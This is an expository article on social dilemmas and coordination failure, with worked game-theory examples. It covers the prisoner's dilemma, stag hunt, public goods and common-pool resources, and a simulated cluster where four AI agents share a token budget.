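# Information sharing and coordination failure as causes of social dilemmas among people and AI agents

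## The basic games and the kinds of information

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by acting for itself, or finds it safer to do so, yet all are worse off if everyone does. Standard examples are fishing fleets that together empty a sea and neighbours who each wait for someone else to mend the road. Social dilemmas are also called "collective action problems", and Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) list "tragedy of the commons" among the other names. Most of the research concerns people, firms and states, but it now also covers AI agents, meaning language models, or policies trained by trial and error, that observe an environment and act in it repeatedly. People have begun to delegate work to such agents, which encounter other people's agents when they share a calendar, codebase or budget.

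### Four agents and one budget

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built a simulated computing cluster with a budget of 100 million output tokens for one night. (Tokens are the fragments of text that providers count to measure a language model's work.) Four researchers each have jobs on the cluster and an agent to look after those jobs. The jobs start automatically in the evening and are due at nine in the morning.

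| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 independent test runs | 72 million | Evidence for Monday's launch decision; every gap will raise questions |
| Viktor | 10 runs, the later ones adding less | 54 million | Wanted tonight for the final version of a paper |
| Omar | 40 independent checks | 72 million | Routine; drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | 2 stages, the second needing the first | 90 million | For an experiment without a date; Friday is fine |

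Demand comes to 288 million tokens, nearly three times the budget. The jobs need about 900 minutes at their planned speed. If the agents leave all 92 running, the budget will run out a little over a third of the way through the night, with almost nothing finished and no way to recover the tokens already used. Somebody has to cut jobs, but an agent that cuts its own user's jobs leaves those tokens to the other three. The budget is a common-pool resource, meaning that many users can draw on it and what one takes is no longer available to the others.

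A dashboard lists every job on the cluster with its owner, speed and spending, along with the tokens that remain, but it does not give people's reasons. Those reasons can include private information, which is something relevant that one member knows and the others cannot observe, such as the fact that Omar's checks are routine or that Rosa can wait until Friday. In one version of the experiment the agents can send each other messages, so Omar's agent could tell the others that his checks are routine. Such messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send and bind nobody. If Viktor's agent reports that his runs are urgent, Nadia's agent cannot check whether that is true.

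A group's loss is measured against the planner benchmark, the best result a single decision maker could reach for the whole group under the same rules. Paliskara and colleagues compute it exactly. They give each job a value that reflects its user's priority, go through the combinations of jobs that fit the budget and the cluster's speed limit, and take the most valuable one. For example, all of Nadia's runs plus five of Viktor's would need 99 million tokens, so they would fit. The agents never see these values and must infer the priorities from what users write. The experiment also includes a coordinator, a single agent that reads all four requests and serves all four users. Its result is a second, lower benchmark, because a model with all the information can still plan badly.

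### Three games for two members

The cluster mixes several problems that are separate in game theory. Suppose only two members share something. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (hold back for the common benefit) or defect (take what it can for itself). In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff to the member who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the member who picks the column. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices in which no member can gain by changing only its own choice. One can find it by checking in each cell whether either member would do better by switching.

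Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings a member 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Since defecting is better either way, both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two accomplices in separate cells, each of whom can go free if he confesses and the other stays silent.

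The argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Knowing more can even lead to mutual defection. If the column member's 5 and 3 are swapped, she does better by cooperating when the row member cooperates, but he still does better by defecting whatever she does. If she knows his payoffs and knows that he is rational, she expects him to defect and defects as well, so both again get 1.

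Stag hunt:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Half a stag is worth 4, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, because in either case a hunter who switches alone does worse. Whether to hunt the stag depends on how confident a hunter is that the other will too. The stag hunt is the two-person case of an assurance game, in which cooperating is best if enough others do so, and risky otherwise. If both hunters end up with hares, the result is a coordination failure, meaning that the group settles in a worse equilibrium although a better one exists. Some authors use the term more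 loosely. Paliskara and colleagues, for example, apply it to almost any way in which separate agents do worse than a single one.

Anti-coordination game (this one is known as chicken):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In an anti-coordination game, a choice has a lower payoff the more others make it, so members do best by choosing differently. In the usual example, two drivers head straight for each other, and cooperating means swerving. Both outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves are equilibria. Neither is bad for the pair as a whole, but each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and the payoffs don't determine which driver will. If each tosses a coin to decide, which is also an equilibrium, they crash one time in four and get an average payoff of 2 each.

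Nadia's and Omar's agents would be in this position if they had the cluster to themselves. Each run uses 1.8 million tokens, so the budget covers 55 of their 80 runs. If both agents cut back evenly, each user gets 27 finished runs. If one insists on all 40, the other can still finish 15. If both insist, and neither speeds up its jobs, the budget runs out with every run about 70 percent done and both users get nothing. With all four users present, the situation also resembles a stag hunt in one respect. Even if Nadia's agent cancelled all its runs, the other three would still want 216 million tokens from a budget of 100 million, so its sacrifice would be wasted unless others cut back too.

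The three games differ in the motive for defecting. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a paper on AI agents with unequal rewards, uses a standard pair of conditions. Greed is present if defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one (5 versus 3 in the first table). Fear is present if defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one (1 versus 0). A game in which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection is a social dilemma if at least one of these conditions holds. The prisoner's dilemma has both, chicken has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear. Raub and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires that individually rational behaviour lead to an outcome worse for each member than cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma clearly qualifies, but whether the stag hunt does depends on what one thinks rational hunters would do,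 and Raub and colleagues themselves call the concept "theory dependent".

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo et al., 2017) extends the three games to agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated world. Such a world has no single action for cooperating, so researchers classify whole policies (rules for how to act in each situation) as cooperating or defecting. They then check whether the rewards these policies earn against each other match the pattern in one of the tables.

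### Larger groups

For more than two members the usual model is the public goods game. A public good is something that everyone in the group can use whether or not they helped to provide it. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran in the laboratory, four players receive 20 tokens each (tokens here being play money that converts into cash) and decide simultaneously how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 to each of the four players, contributors or not. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ, then

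payoff of player *i* = 20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄)

Each contributed token therefore leaves its owner 0.6 worse off and gives the other three players a total of 1.2. If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player free rides, meaning they share the benefit without contributing, while the other three contribute everything, the free rider gets 44 and the others get 24 each. A player who contributes everything while the other three free ride ends with 8. Whatever the others do, a player ends with 12 more by free riding than by contributing everything. This is the prisoner's dilemma with more players, and Mancur Olson and Garrett Hardin made its logic famous in the 1960s.

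That result holds even when everyone knows the rules. Fehr and Gächter made sure that all players knew the payoff formula and knew that the others knew it. Players who care only about money should contribute nothing even when the same four people play together for ten rounds, as long as they know there are ten. They have no reason to contribute in the last round, so contributing in the ninth can't encourage others to contribute in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

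A small change in the rules would turn this into an assurance game. Suppose the project paid out only if all four players contributed everything, a variant that was not part of the experiment. If the other three contributed everything, a player who held back would keep 20 tokens but forgo 32, so full contribution would be an equilibrium. Zero contribution would still be one too, because a lone contributor would lose all 20 tokens. Failure would look the same to an observer in both games, with all four players keeping their tokens.

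Public goods and common-pool resources are both open to everyone, but using a common-pool resource leaves less of it for others. Groups ruin a common-pool resource by taking too much, whereas they fail to provide a public good by giving too little. During the fuel shortage of 1979, American motorists fought over places in line at petrol stations. Fehr and Gächter treat the orderly queue as a public good, since everybody is better off when people keep to it. The petrol was a common-pool resource, because a gallon in one tank was not available for another.

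The incentive is much the same in both cases, and the problem gets worse with more people. *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, gives an example in which 100 people can each drive or walk. Driving is worth 10 to the driver but does 100 of environmental damage, which is shared equally among everyone. Walking is worth 1 and does no damage. Each driver bears only 1 of the damage he causes, so driving gains him 9 while walking would gain him 1, and everyone drives. Each person then bears 100 of damage and ends up at −90, whereas each would have had 1 if everyone had walked.

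### What members may not know

A member of a group may not know the others' aims, their actions, the state of the resource, or what the others know. A member may lack only some of this information. On the simulated cluster, the agents can see each other's actions on the dashboard but have to guess each other's aims. In the public goods game, the aims are fairly clear because everyone plays for money, but in the basic version players learn only the group's total after each round. A total of 60 could come from three players who gave their full 20 and one free rider, or from four players who gave 15 each.

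The state of a resource can be partly visible. The cluster's dashboard shows the remaining budget, but it underestimates how much jobs like Nadia's will use by up to about 10 percent, and only her agent has the file with the better figures. Agents can also be unsure what others know. Each can open the same policy document, but none can see whether the others have read it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this last and least obvious kind of ignorance with a class whose instructor will be late. If every student has heard this privately, the fact is mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, though each may believe that she alone does. Once a student mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

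The distinction can change what people do. Suppose Ann and Ben are at a picnic and both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and that he will ring a bell until every messy diner has wiped. Both already knew that somebody was messy. But Ann did not know that Ben knew it, because her own face might have been clean, and then he would have seen only clean faces. After the announcement, she can reason that if her face were clean, Ben would have wiped his at the first ring. He did not, so hers must be messy. Ben reasons the same way, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. With *k* messy diners it takes *k* rings, and without the announcement nobody would ever wipe.

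In a stag hunt, it matters a great deal whether the hunters learn something separately or together. Each hunter goes for the stag only if he expects the other to go. If each is told privately that today is a good day for stag, neither knows what the other has heard. An announcement in front of both removes that doubt. The same announcement would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player gets a higher payoff by defecting even when he is certain that the other will cooperate.

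### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree about what chiefly makes groups fail. Some blame private incentives, and think that most real dilemmas resemble the first table, where members free ride even if they understand each other perfectly. Others blame uncertain expectations, and think that many groups would cooperate if each member could count on the rest. A third explanation is private information. The members might well accept a common plan, but the facts needed to find it are scattered among them. The right remedy depends on the cause. Fining free riders is the wrong remedy for a group that lacks only assurance, and better communication may do little for a group whose members profit from defecting.

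Results from human groups cannot settle whether incentives, expectations or scattered information do most to make groups of AI agents fail. An AI agent's aims come from its training and its user's instructions, and it has no salary or harvest of its own at stake. Researchers also often study agents in self-play, where every member of the group is a copy of the same model. Copies might predict one another more easily than strangers would, or they might all make the same mistake at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classes miscoordination and conflict as separate ways for groups of agents to fail and lists information asymmetries among the risk factors, but this classification does not show which cause does the most damage.

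## The view that private incentives are the cause

The view that private incentives cause social dilemmas rests largely on three works: H. Scott Gordon's 1954 paper on fisheries, Mancur Olson's 1965 book on interest groups and Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on population. In all three, individuals decide alone whether to take an action whose costs or benefits fall largely on others.

### Fishermen and herdsmen

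In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. Catches had not grown for years despite many more fishermen and traps, and the fishermen earned little. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954), he attributed such poverty to the fact that nobody owns the fish. He argued that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent", meaning that the value of the catch does not exceed the cost of fishing.

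The surplus disappears as more people take up fishing. Someone considering buying a boat compares the average catch per boat with the cost of running one, because the average is roughly what he will bring home. But part of his catch is fish that others would have caught, so the fleet's total catch rises by less than his own, and perhaps by less than his boat costs. He joins anyway, and others follow until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat, which leaves no surplus. A sole owner of the fishing ground would stop adding boats much earlier, when one more would add no more to the total catch than it cost.

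Everyone in this story understands the situation. A fisherman who foresees the outcome still has no reason to stay ashore, because he would only leave more fish for the others. Gordon saw some truth in the old saying that "everybody's property is nobody's property". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes this passage in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*.

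Hardin, a biologist, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which he wrote mainly to argue for limits on population growth. In his example, herdsmen share a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the proceeds, which Hardin puts at nearly +1. The overgrazing does about as much harm, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that economists usually credit Gordon and Anthony Scott with this theory and that Hardin mentions neither, although he does acknowledge William Forster Lloyd's lectures from the 1830s.

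### Eight users of one pool

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, used a laboratory game in which one can calculate the loss. Eight players each have some tokens to invest. A token in a private account pays 5. The tokens in a common pool pay the group 23*X* − 0.25*X*² altogether, where *X* is the number that all eight have put in, and the players divide this in proportion to their tokens. Each token in the pool therefore pays 23 − 0.25*X*, which means that every additional token lowers the return on all of them by 0.25. Since the tokens could have earned 5 each elsewhere, the group's net gain from the pool is

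23*X* − 0.25*X*² − 5*X* = 18*X* − 0.25*X*²

This is highest at *X* = 36, where it comes to 324.

Suppose the players have agreed on 36 tokens, an average of 4.5 each. If a player with 4.5 tokens in the pool adds one more, he gains 7.625 and the other seven together lose 7.875. The group is only 0.25 worse off, but he is well ahead, and the other seven face the same temptation. If player *i* puts in *x*ᵢ tokens, his own net gain is

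*x*ᵢ × (18 − 0.25*X*)

One more token brings a player 18 − 0.25*X* but lowers the return on each token he already has in the pool by 0.25. He should stop when the gain equals his total loss on those tokens, at *x*ᵢ = 72 − *X*. If all eight players do this, *X* = 8 × (72 − *X*), so *X* = 64 and each puts in 8 tokens. The net gain is then 128, about 40 percent of what was possible.

Expectations do play some part here, but a player does best to take more when the others hold back. His best choice is about 20 tokens if the other seven keep to their 31.5, and 8 if they put in 56. Every equilibrium of the game also has the same total of 64, so, unlike in the stag hunt, the players could not reach a better equilibrium by trusting each other more.

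The number of users matters a great deal. With *n* users the equilibrium total is 72*n*/(*n* + 1), which gives the following results for the same pool:

| Users | Tokens in the pool | Net gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 324 | 100% |
| 2 | 48 | 288 | 89% |
| 8 | 64 | 128 | 40% |
| 100 | 71.3 | 12.7 | 4% |

As the number of users grows, the total put into the pool approaches 72 tokens. At that point a token earns 5 in the pool, the same as it would elsewhere, so no surplus is left, as in Gordon's fishery. Two users lose only about a tenth of the possible gain. The harm from the same incentive can therefore range from minor to ruinous, depending on the number of users.

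### A stock that grows back

In that game the pool is fully restored each time, whereas a fish stock depends on what fishermen left the year before. David Levhari and Leonard Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, analysed two countries that fish the same stock season after season. The stock is measured so that it would settle at 1 if nobody fished. In the version worked out here, next season's stock is the amount left in the sea raised to the power 0.5, so leaving 0.25 produces a stock of 0.5. Each country's satisfaction is the logarithm of its catch, so a 1 percent larger catch always adds the same amount of satisfaction. The discount factor is 0.9, so satisfaction next season counts for 0.9 times as much as satisfaction today.

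To decide how much to leave, a country has to know what a larger stock is worth. Let a 1 percent larger catch be worth 1 unit and a 1 percent larger stock be worth *A*. With a 1 percent larger stock, the country can catch 1 percent more and also leave 1 percent more. Because of the exponent, next season's stock is then 0.5 percent larger, and the country counts that at 0.9. Therefore

*A* = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × *A*

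and *A* is about 1.82. Leaving 1 percent more fish in the sea is worth 0.45 × 1.82, or about 0.82. With logarithmic satisfaction, it follows that a country wants the amount left in the sea to be 0.82 times its own catch.

A planner who controls the whole catch takes 55 percent of the stock and leaves 45 percent, which is 0.82 times the catch. When the two countries decide separately, each weighs the fish left in the sea against only its own catch, although both countries will share those fish. In equilibrium each takes 35.5 percent, and they leave 29 percent, which is 0.82 times one country's catch. With these numbers, the long-run stock equals the fraction left, so it is 0.45 under the planner and about a third lower, 0.29, in equilibrium. Each country then catches about a sixth less per season than under the planner, although it takes a larger share of the stock.

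In this model the fish stock survives, unlike Hardin's pasture, because neither country wants to be without fish later and a small stock grows back very quickly. In other models, users deplete the resource if they are impatient enough. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) cite such models in *Draining the Energy Commons* and conclude that the AI agents in their own experiment drained an energy reserve much as impatient users would.

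Patience helps in the fishery too, but even very patient countries leave fewer fish than a planner would. With a discount factor of 0.5, a planner would leave 25 percent of the stock and the two countries would leave 14 percent. As the factor approaches 1, these figures rise towards 50 and 33 percent.

All these figures assume that the countries respond only to the current size of the stock, but countries could also respond to each other's past behaviour. Each could take only 27.5 percent, half of the planner's catch, on the understanding that if either takes more, both will go back to 35.5 percent for good. A country that cheats gets a larger catch for one season and smaller catches later. With the numbers used here, cheating stops being worthwhile once the discount factor is above roughly 0.55, so restraint is an equilibrium at 0.9. Overuse is still an equilibrium too, so the fishery now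 resembles a stag hunt.

This is a serious problem for the view that incentives alone explain failure, at least where the same few users meet indefinitely. Defenders of the view can reply that the threat works only if each user can see what the others take. The threat is also harder to sustain with many users, and it fails if everyone knows which season will be the last, for the same reason that selfish players give nothing in ten rounds of the public goods game.

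### Why large groups stay unorganised

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) deals with groups that provide too little of a shared good. It argues against the belief, then common among political scientists, that people with a common interest will tend to organise and pursue it. Olson modelled such groups on producers in a competitive market. All producers in an industry would like a higher price, but a producer who cuts his output to raise it sells less and gets practically the same price as before. If the producers seek a government tariff instead, they need a lobby, and a producer who pays for the lobby is in much the same position. His money is unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes, and if it passes, he gets the higher price whether he paid or not.

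Olson explicitly denied that his conclusion depends on ignorance or disagreement. It holds, he wrote, "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group about the common good". He also considered the objection that a sensible member would pay because otherwise the others would stop paying too. He answered that in a large organisation nobody would notice one missing contribution, so nobody would stop paying because of it. He thought even strong loyalty made little difference. Citizens have patriotism, a common culture and an obvious need for law and order, yet no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

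Small groups are different. According to Olson, a member may pay for a public good alone if

his share of the group's gain > cost of the good ÷ the group's gain

Suppose a campaign for a tariff costs 200 and is worth 1,000 to an industry. If the industry has four equal firms, each gains 250 from the tariff, so any of them would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign. If there are ten equal firms, each gains 100 and none will pay alone. If one of the ten is large enough to receive 30 percent of the gain, it will pay the full 200 and the other nine will benefit without paying. Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

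Even when somebody pays, the group usually gets too little of the good, because the member who pays stops when his share of the benefit from the next unit no longer covers its cost. David Hume had noticed the effect of group size in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, because each will try to leave the work to the rest.

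Olson's claim about shares holds only if each member's benefit shrinks as the group grows, but a lighthouse serves a hundred ships as well as ten. Similarly, if the return to each player in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game stayed at 0.4, a player would lose 0.6 tokens for each token contributed in a group of forty, just as in a group of four, so the incentive to free ride would be no stronger. For goods like these, Olson has to rely on his other argument, that in a large group nobody notices who stops contributing.

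Olson argues that unions and farm lobbies exist because they offer selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has borne a share of the cost. Olson (2008) gives examples in *collective action*, an article for a dictionary of economics. Some unions make membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farmers receive from associated cooperatives and insurance companies. Associations of physicians and lawyers offer publications, referrals and insurance. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed also have common interests but mostly lack selective incentives, and no major country has an organisation to which most of its consumers belong.

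This fits the theory well but isn't a severe test of it. Almost any lasting organisation offers its members something besides the public good, so researchers can usually find a selective incentive afterwards. It is also hard to tell how many members joined because of that incentive.

Olson's claim later became known as the "zero contribution thesis", as Elinor Ostrom notes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000). The name overstates the claim, since Olson expected some voluntary contributions in small groups.

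### What would have to change

If private incentives are the main cause, better information and more conversation should achieve little on their own. The eight players can know the formula and promise each other to stop at 36 tokens, but another token will still bring its owner 7.625. Likewise, if Rosa's agent tells the other three agents on the computing cluster that her experiment can wait until Friday, they learn that she would lose little by giving way, but each can still serve its own user better by leaving that user's jobs running. This prediction fits poorly with experiments in which players talk and with the communities Ostrom studied that manage their own pastures and fisheries.

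Hardin also doubted appeals to conscience. He argued that someone who holds back when asked to will suspect that the others privately think him a fool for standing aside while they use the commons.

The remedy is to change the payoffs. In the game with eight players, a fee of 7.875 on each token in the pool would be enough. The fee equals what an additional token costs the other seven players when the total is 36, and it makes 4.5 tokens each player's best choice if the others also choose 4.5. Olson's selective incentives also change the payoffs, by attaching a private gain to contributing or a private loss to free riding.

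Gordon and Hardin favoured different remedies. Hardin wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and legal limits. Gordon blamed the lack of property rights, and governments later applied his argument by giving fishermen tradable rights to catch a certain amount, known as quotas. Karpoff (2021) considers Hardin's account conceptually flawed because it blames free will in a world of limited resources and so leads to coercive regulation, whereas Gordon and other economists had already pointed to property rights. The dispute matters more for policy than for the question of what causes failure, since a tax and a quota both work by making overuse unprofitable.

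### Why contributions decline

The plainest objection is that people contribute when the theory predicts they will not. John Ledyard (1995), in *Public Goods*, a survey of laboratory experiments, reported that players who meet only once, or are in the first rounds of a longer game, typically give about half of what would be best for the group. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked 44 students to state how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other members of their group, with real money depending on their answers. About half gave more when the others gave more, while about 30 percent gave nothing whatever the others did.

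Defenders of the incentive view reply by pointing to later rounds. Ledyard also found that contributions fall as the game goes on. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) combined the final rounds of twelve public goods experiments with 1,042 participants and found that 73 percent contributed nothing, as the theory predicts for selfish players. The decline is among the best-established findings in the field, but it has more than one possible explanation.

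One explanation is that players contribute at first out of habit or because they misunderstand the game, and gradually learn that free riding earns them more. Another is that many of them would have kept contributing if the others had, but stop because they see free riders in the group. A single free rider can bring contributions almost to zero even when everyone else is willing to reciprocate. Suppose that three of four players contribute all 20 of their tokens in the first round and afterwards give the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round, while the fourth never contributes. The three each give 13.3 tokens in the second round, 8.9 in the third, and about half a token by the tenth.

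James Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, tested whether players contribute less over time because they learn that free riding earns them more. After ten rounds, he surprised them with a new start. If learning were the whole explanation, contributions should have stayed low. Instead they jumped, and in groups whose members had stayed together, they returned to roughly their starting level.

In another version of Fehr and Gächter's experiments, players could pay to reduce the income of others after seeing what each had contributed. Contributions stopped declining, and in groups that stayed together they rose close to the maximum. The result supports the claim that payoffs must change, because the fines made free riding expensive. But fining someone also costs the punisher money, while the whole group benefits, so a player who cared only about his own earnings would leave the punishing to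 others. The fines worked because some players were willing to act against their private incentives.

Free riding therefore seems to start the decline, and much of the further decline comes from players who give less because they expect others to give less. For those players, the game is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, even though its monetary payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

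## The view that uncertain expectations are the cause

A second explanation of social dilemmas starts with players who stop contributing because they expect others to stop. These players are not free riders in Olson's sense, since they would gladly contribute if everyone else did. Its defenders hold that many supposed free-rider problems are assurance games, in which most members would cooperate if they trusted the rest to do so.

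Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, compared the two situations while studying how much a society should save, and Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates both games. In the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person prefers not to save whatever the others do. In the "assurance problem", each person prefers to save if all the others do, and otherwise prefers not to. The assurance problem therefore has a second equilibrium, in which everyone saves and everyone is better off than if no one did.

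The exception can come from how a good works, as with the project that pays out only if all four players contribute everything. It can also come from what people care about. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, a player who contributes 20 tokens alongside three full contributors earns 12 tokens less than if she had contributed nothing. If doing her share in a joint effort is worth more than 12 tokens to her, but contributing alone is worth nothing, she is in an assurance game.

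In *Institutions and the Free Rider*, Runge (1984) gave such fair-mindedness a large role. He argued that the prisoner's dilemma helps to explain how institutions break down but not why people build them. If each member's best choice depends on what the others do, members have a reason to set up rules so that each knows what to expect from the rest. With such rules, contributing voluntarily can be the best choice even for someone who maximises his own utility. Hardin's herdsman, by contrast, adds an animal whatever he expects his neighbours to do.

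In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that the stag hunt is at least as good a model of the social contract as the prisoner's dilemma. One of his examples, taken from Hume, is two men in a boat that moves only if both row. Neither man gains by resting while the other rows, but rowing alone is wasted effort.

To tell the two kinds of game apart, one can ask what people would do if they were sure how the others would act. The experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr did roughly that, and its results don't fully support either side. Assurance would have helped with the students who matched what others gave, but not with the smaller number who never gave anything.

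### How confident a hunter has to be

In the stag hunt described earlier, each hunter gets 4 from a joint stag, 0 from a failed attempt and 3 from a hare. If a hunter thinks that the other will go for the stag with probability *p*, going for it himself is worth 4*p* on average. He should do so if 4*p* is at least 3, so *p* must be at least 3/4. For any two-person assurance game,

belief needed = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

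where the loss is what a cooperator forgoes if the other lets him down (here 3) and the gain is what cooperating adds if the other cooperates too (here 4 − 3 = 1).

Now suppose that it takes ten hunters to bring down the stag, with the same payoffs for each. A hunter who goes after the stag then needs all nine others to turn up. If each does so independently with probability *p*, the chance that all nine do is *p*⁹, which reaches 3/4 only when *p* is about 0.97. A hunter who thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to turn up puts the chance that all nine do at 39 percent, so he does better hunting hare.

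| Hunters needed | How likely each of the others must be to come |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.7% |

Large groups can therefore fail even if nobody wants to free ride. Olson's observation that they organise less easily than small ones is consistent with both free riding and uncertain expectations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) examined whether people respond to the belief threshold. It pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants, who changed partners between rounds and could not communicate. More participants chose the stag when the threshold was lower, and this relationship grew stronger with experience. In the two games with a threshold of only 1/3, at least 90 percent chose the stag in the eighth round.

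Three of the eight experiments included a game equivalent, after rescaling, to the one with payoffs 4, 3 and 0. In that game, 60 percent of participants chose the stag in the first round and 56 percent in the eighth. But by the eighth round, everyone hunted the stag in some sessions and nobody did in others. The payoffs were equivalent in all these sessions, so payoffs alone cannot explain the difference. A dislike of gambling does not seem to explain why people choose the hare either. Dal Bó and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which some sessions used a payment method meant to make participants neutral towards risk, and this did not change how they played.

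### What repetition does to the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a 75 percent chance of another, so they play four rounds on average. Each player chooses either to always defect or to cooperate until betrayed, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good.

The game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who cooperate until betrayed each earn 3 per round, or 12 on average. Two constant defectors each earn 1 per round, or 4 on average. If a constant defector plays against someone who cooperates until betrayed, the defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 8. The other player earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 3.

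| | Cooperate until betrayed | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| Always defect | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt. A player who cooperates gains 4 if the other does too and loses 1 if the other defects. If a player believes there is at least a 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, chance that the other will cooperate until betrayed, doing the same is at least as good as defecting.

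The result depends on how likely the players are to meet again. The belief needed falls to about 6 percent if the chance of another round is 90 percent, and rises to 50 percent if that chance is 60 percent. Below a 50 percent chance of another round, defecting is better even against someone who is certain to cooperate, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, the rate of cooperation in experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas varies with a threshold calculated this way.

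The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose Fehr and Gächter's four players had a 75 percent chance of another round each time, instead of a fixed ten rounds, and could see who had contributed. Each player either always free rides or contributes everything until somebody free rides. If the other three all contribute at first, a player who contributes earns 128 tokens on average, 24 more than the 104 from free riding. If at least one of the others free rides from the start, a player who contributes earns 12 tokens less than by free riding. A player therefore needs to believe there is at least a 12 ÷ (12 + 24), or one in three, chance that all three others will contribute. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to contribute, each must be at least about 69 percent likely to do so.

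Punishment can have a similar effect. Suppose that in a single round, a cooperator lowers the payoff of anyone who defects against him by 3 without changing his own. The defector then gets 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 he would get by cooperating. Two defectors still get 1 each, because only cooperators punish. A player should now cooperate if he thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) argues more generally that the usual remedies for prisoner's dilemmas lead to assurance games.

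Repetition narrows the dispute between the two views. Incentives still matter, because only the loss of later cooperation makes defecting unattractive. But where people keep meeting and can see what others did, as in the fishery with two countries, expectations help decide whether a group ends up cooperating or defecting. The calculation leaves out many other plans, such as defecting occasionally or forgiving a single betrayal, so 0.2 is a guide to how risky cooperation is rather than an exact prediction.

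### Failure without temptation

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma a player can always hope to exploit someone who cooperates. The experiments that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, conducted with students in Texas took that motive away. Each of 14 to 16 players chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating, and then learned the lowest effort in the group. A player's payoff in dollars for the round was

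0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort

If everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30, the highest payoff in the game. If everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.70. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. Any common effort is an equilibrium, because going higher alone costs money without raising the minimum, and nobody can gain by slacking while the others work, since that lowers the minimum.

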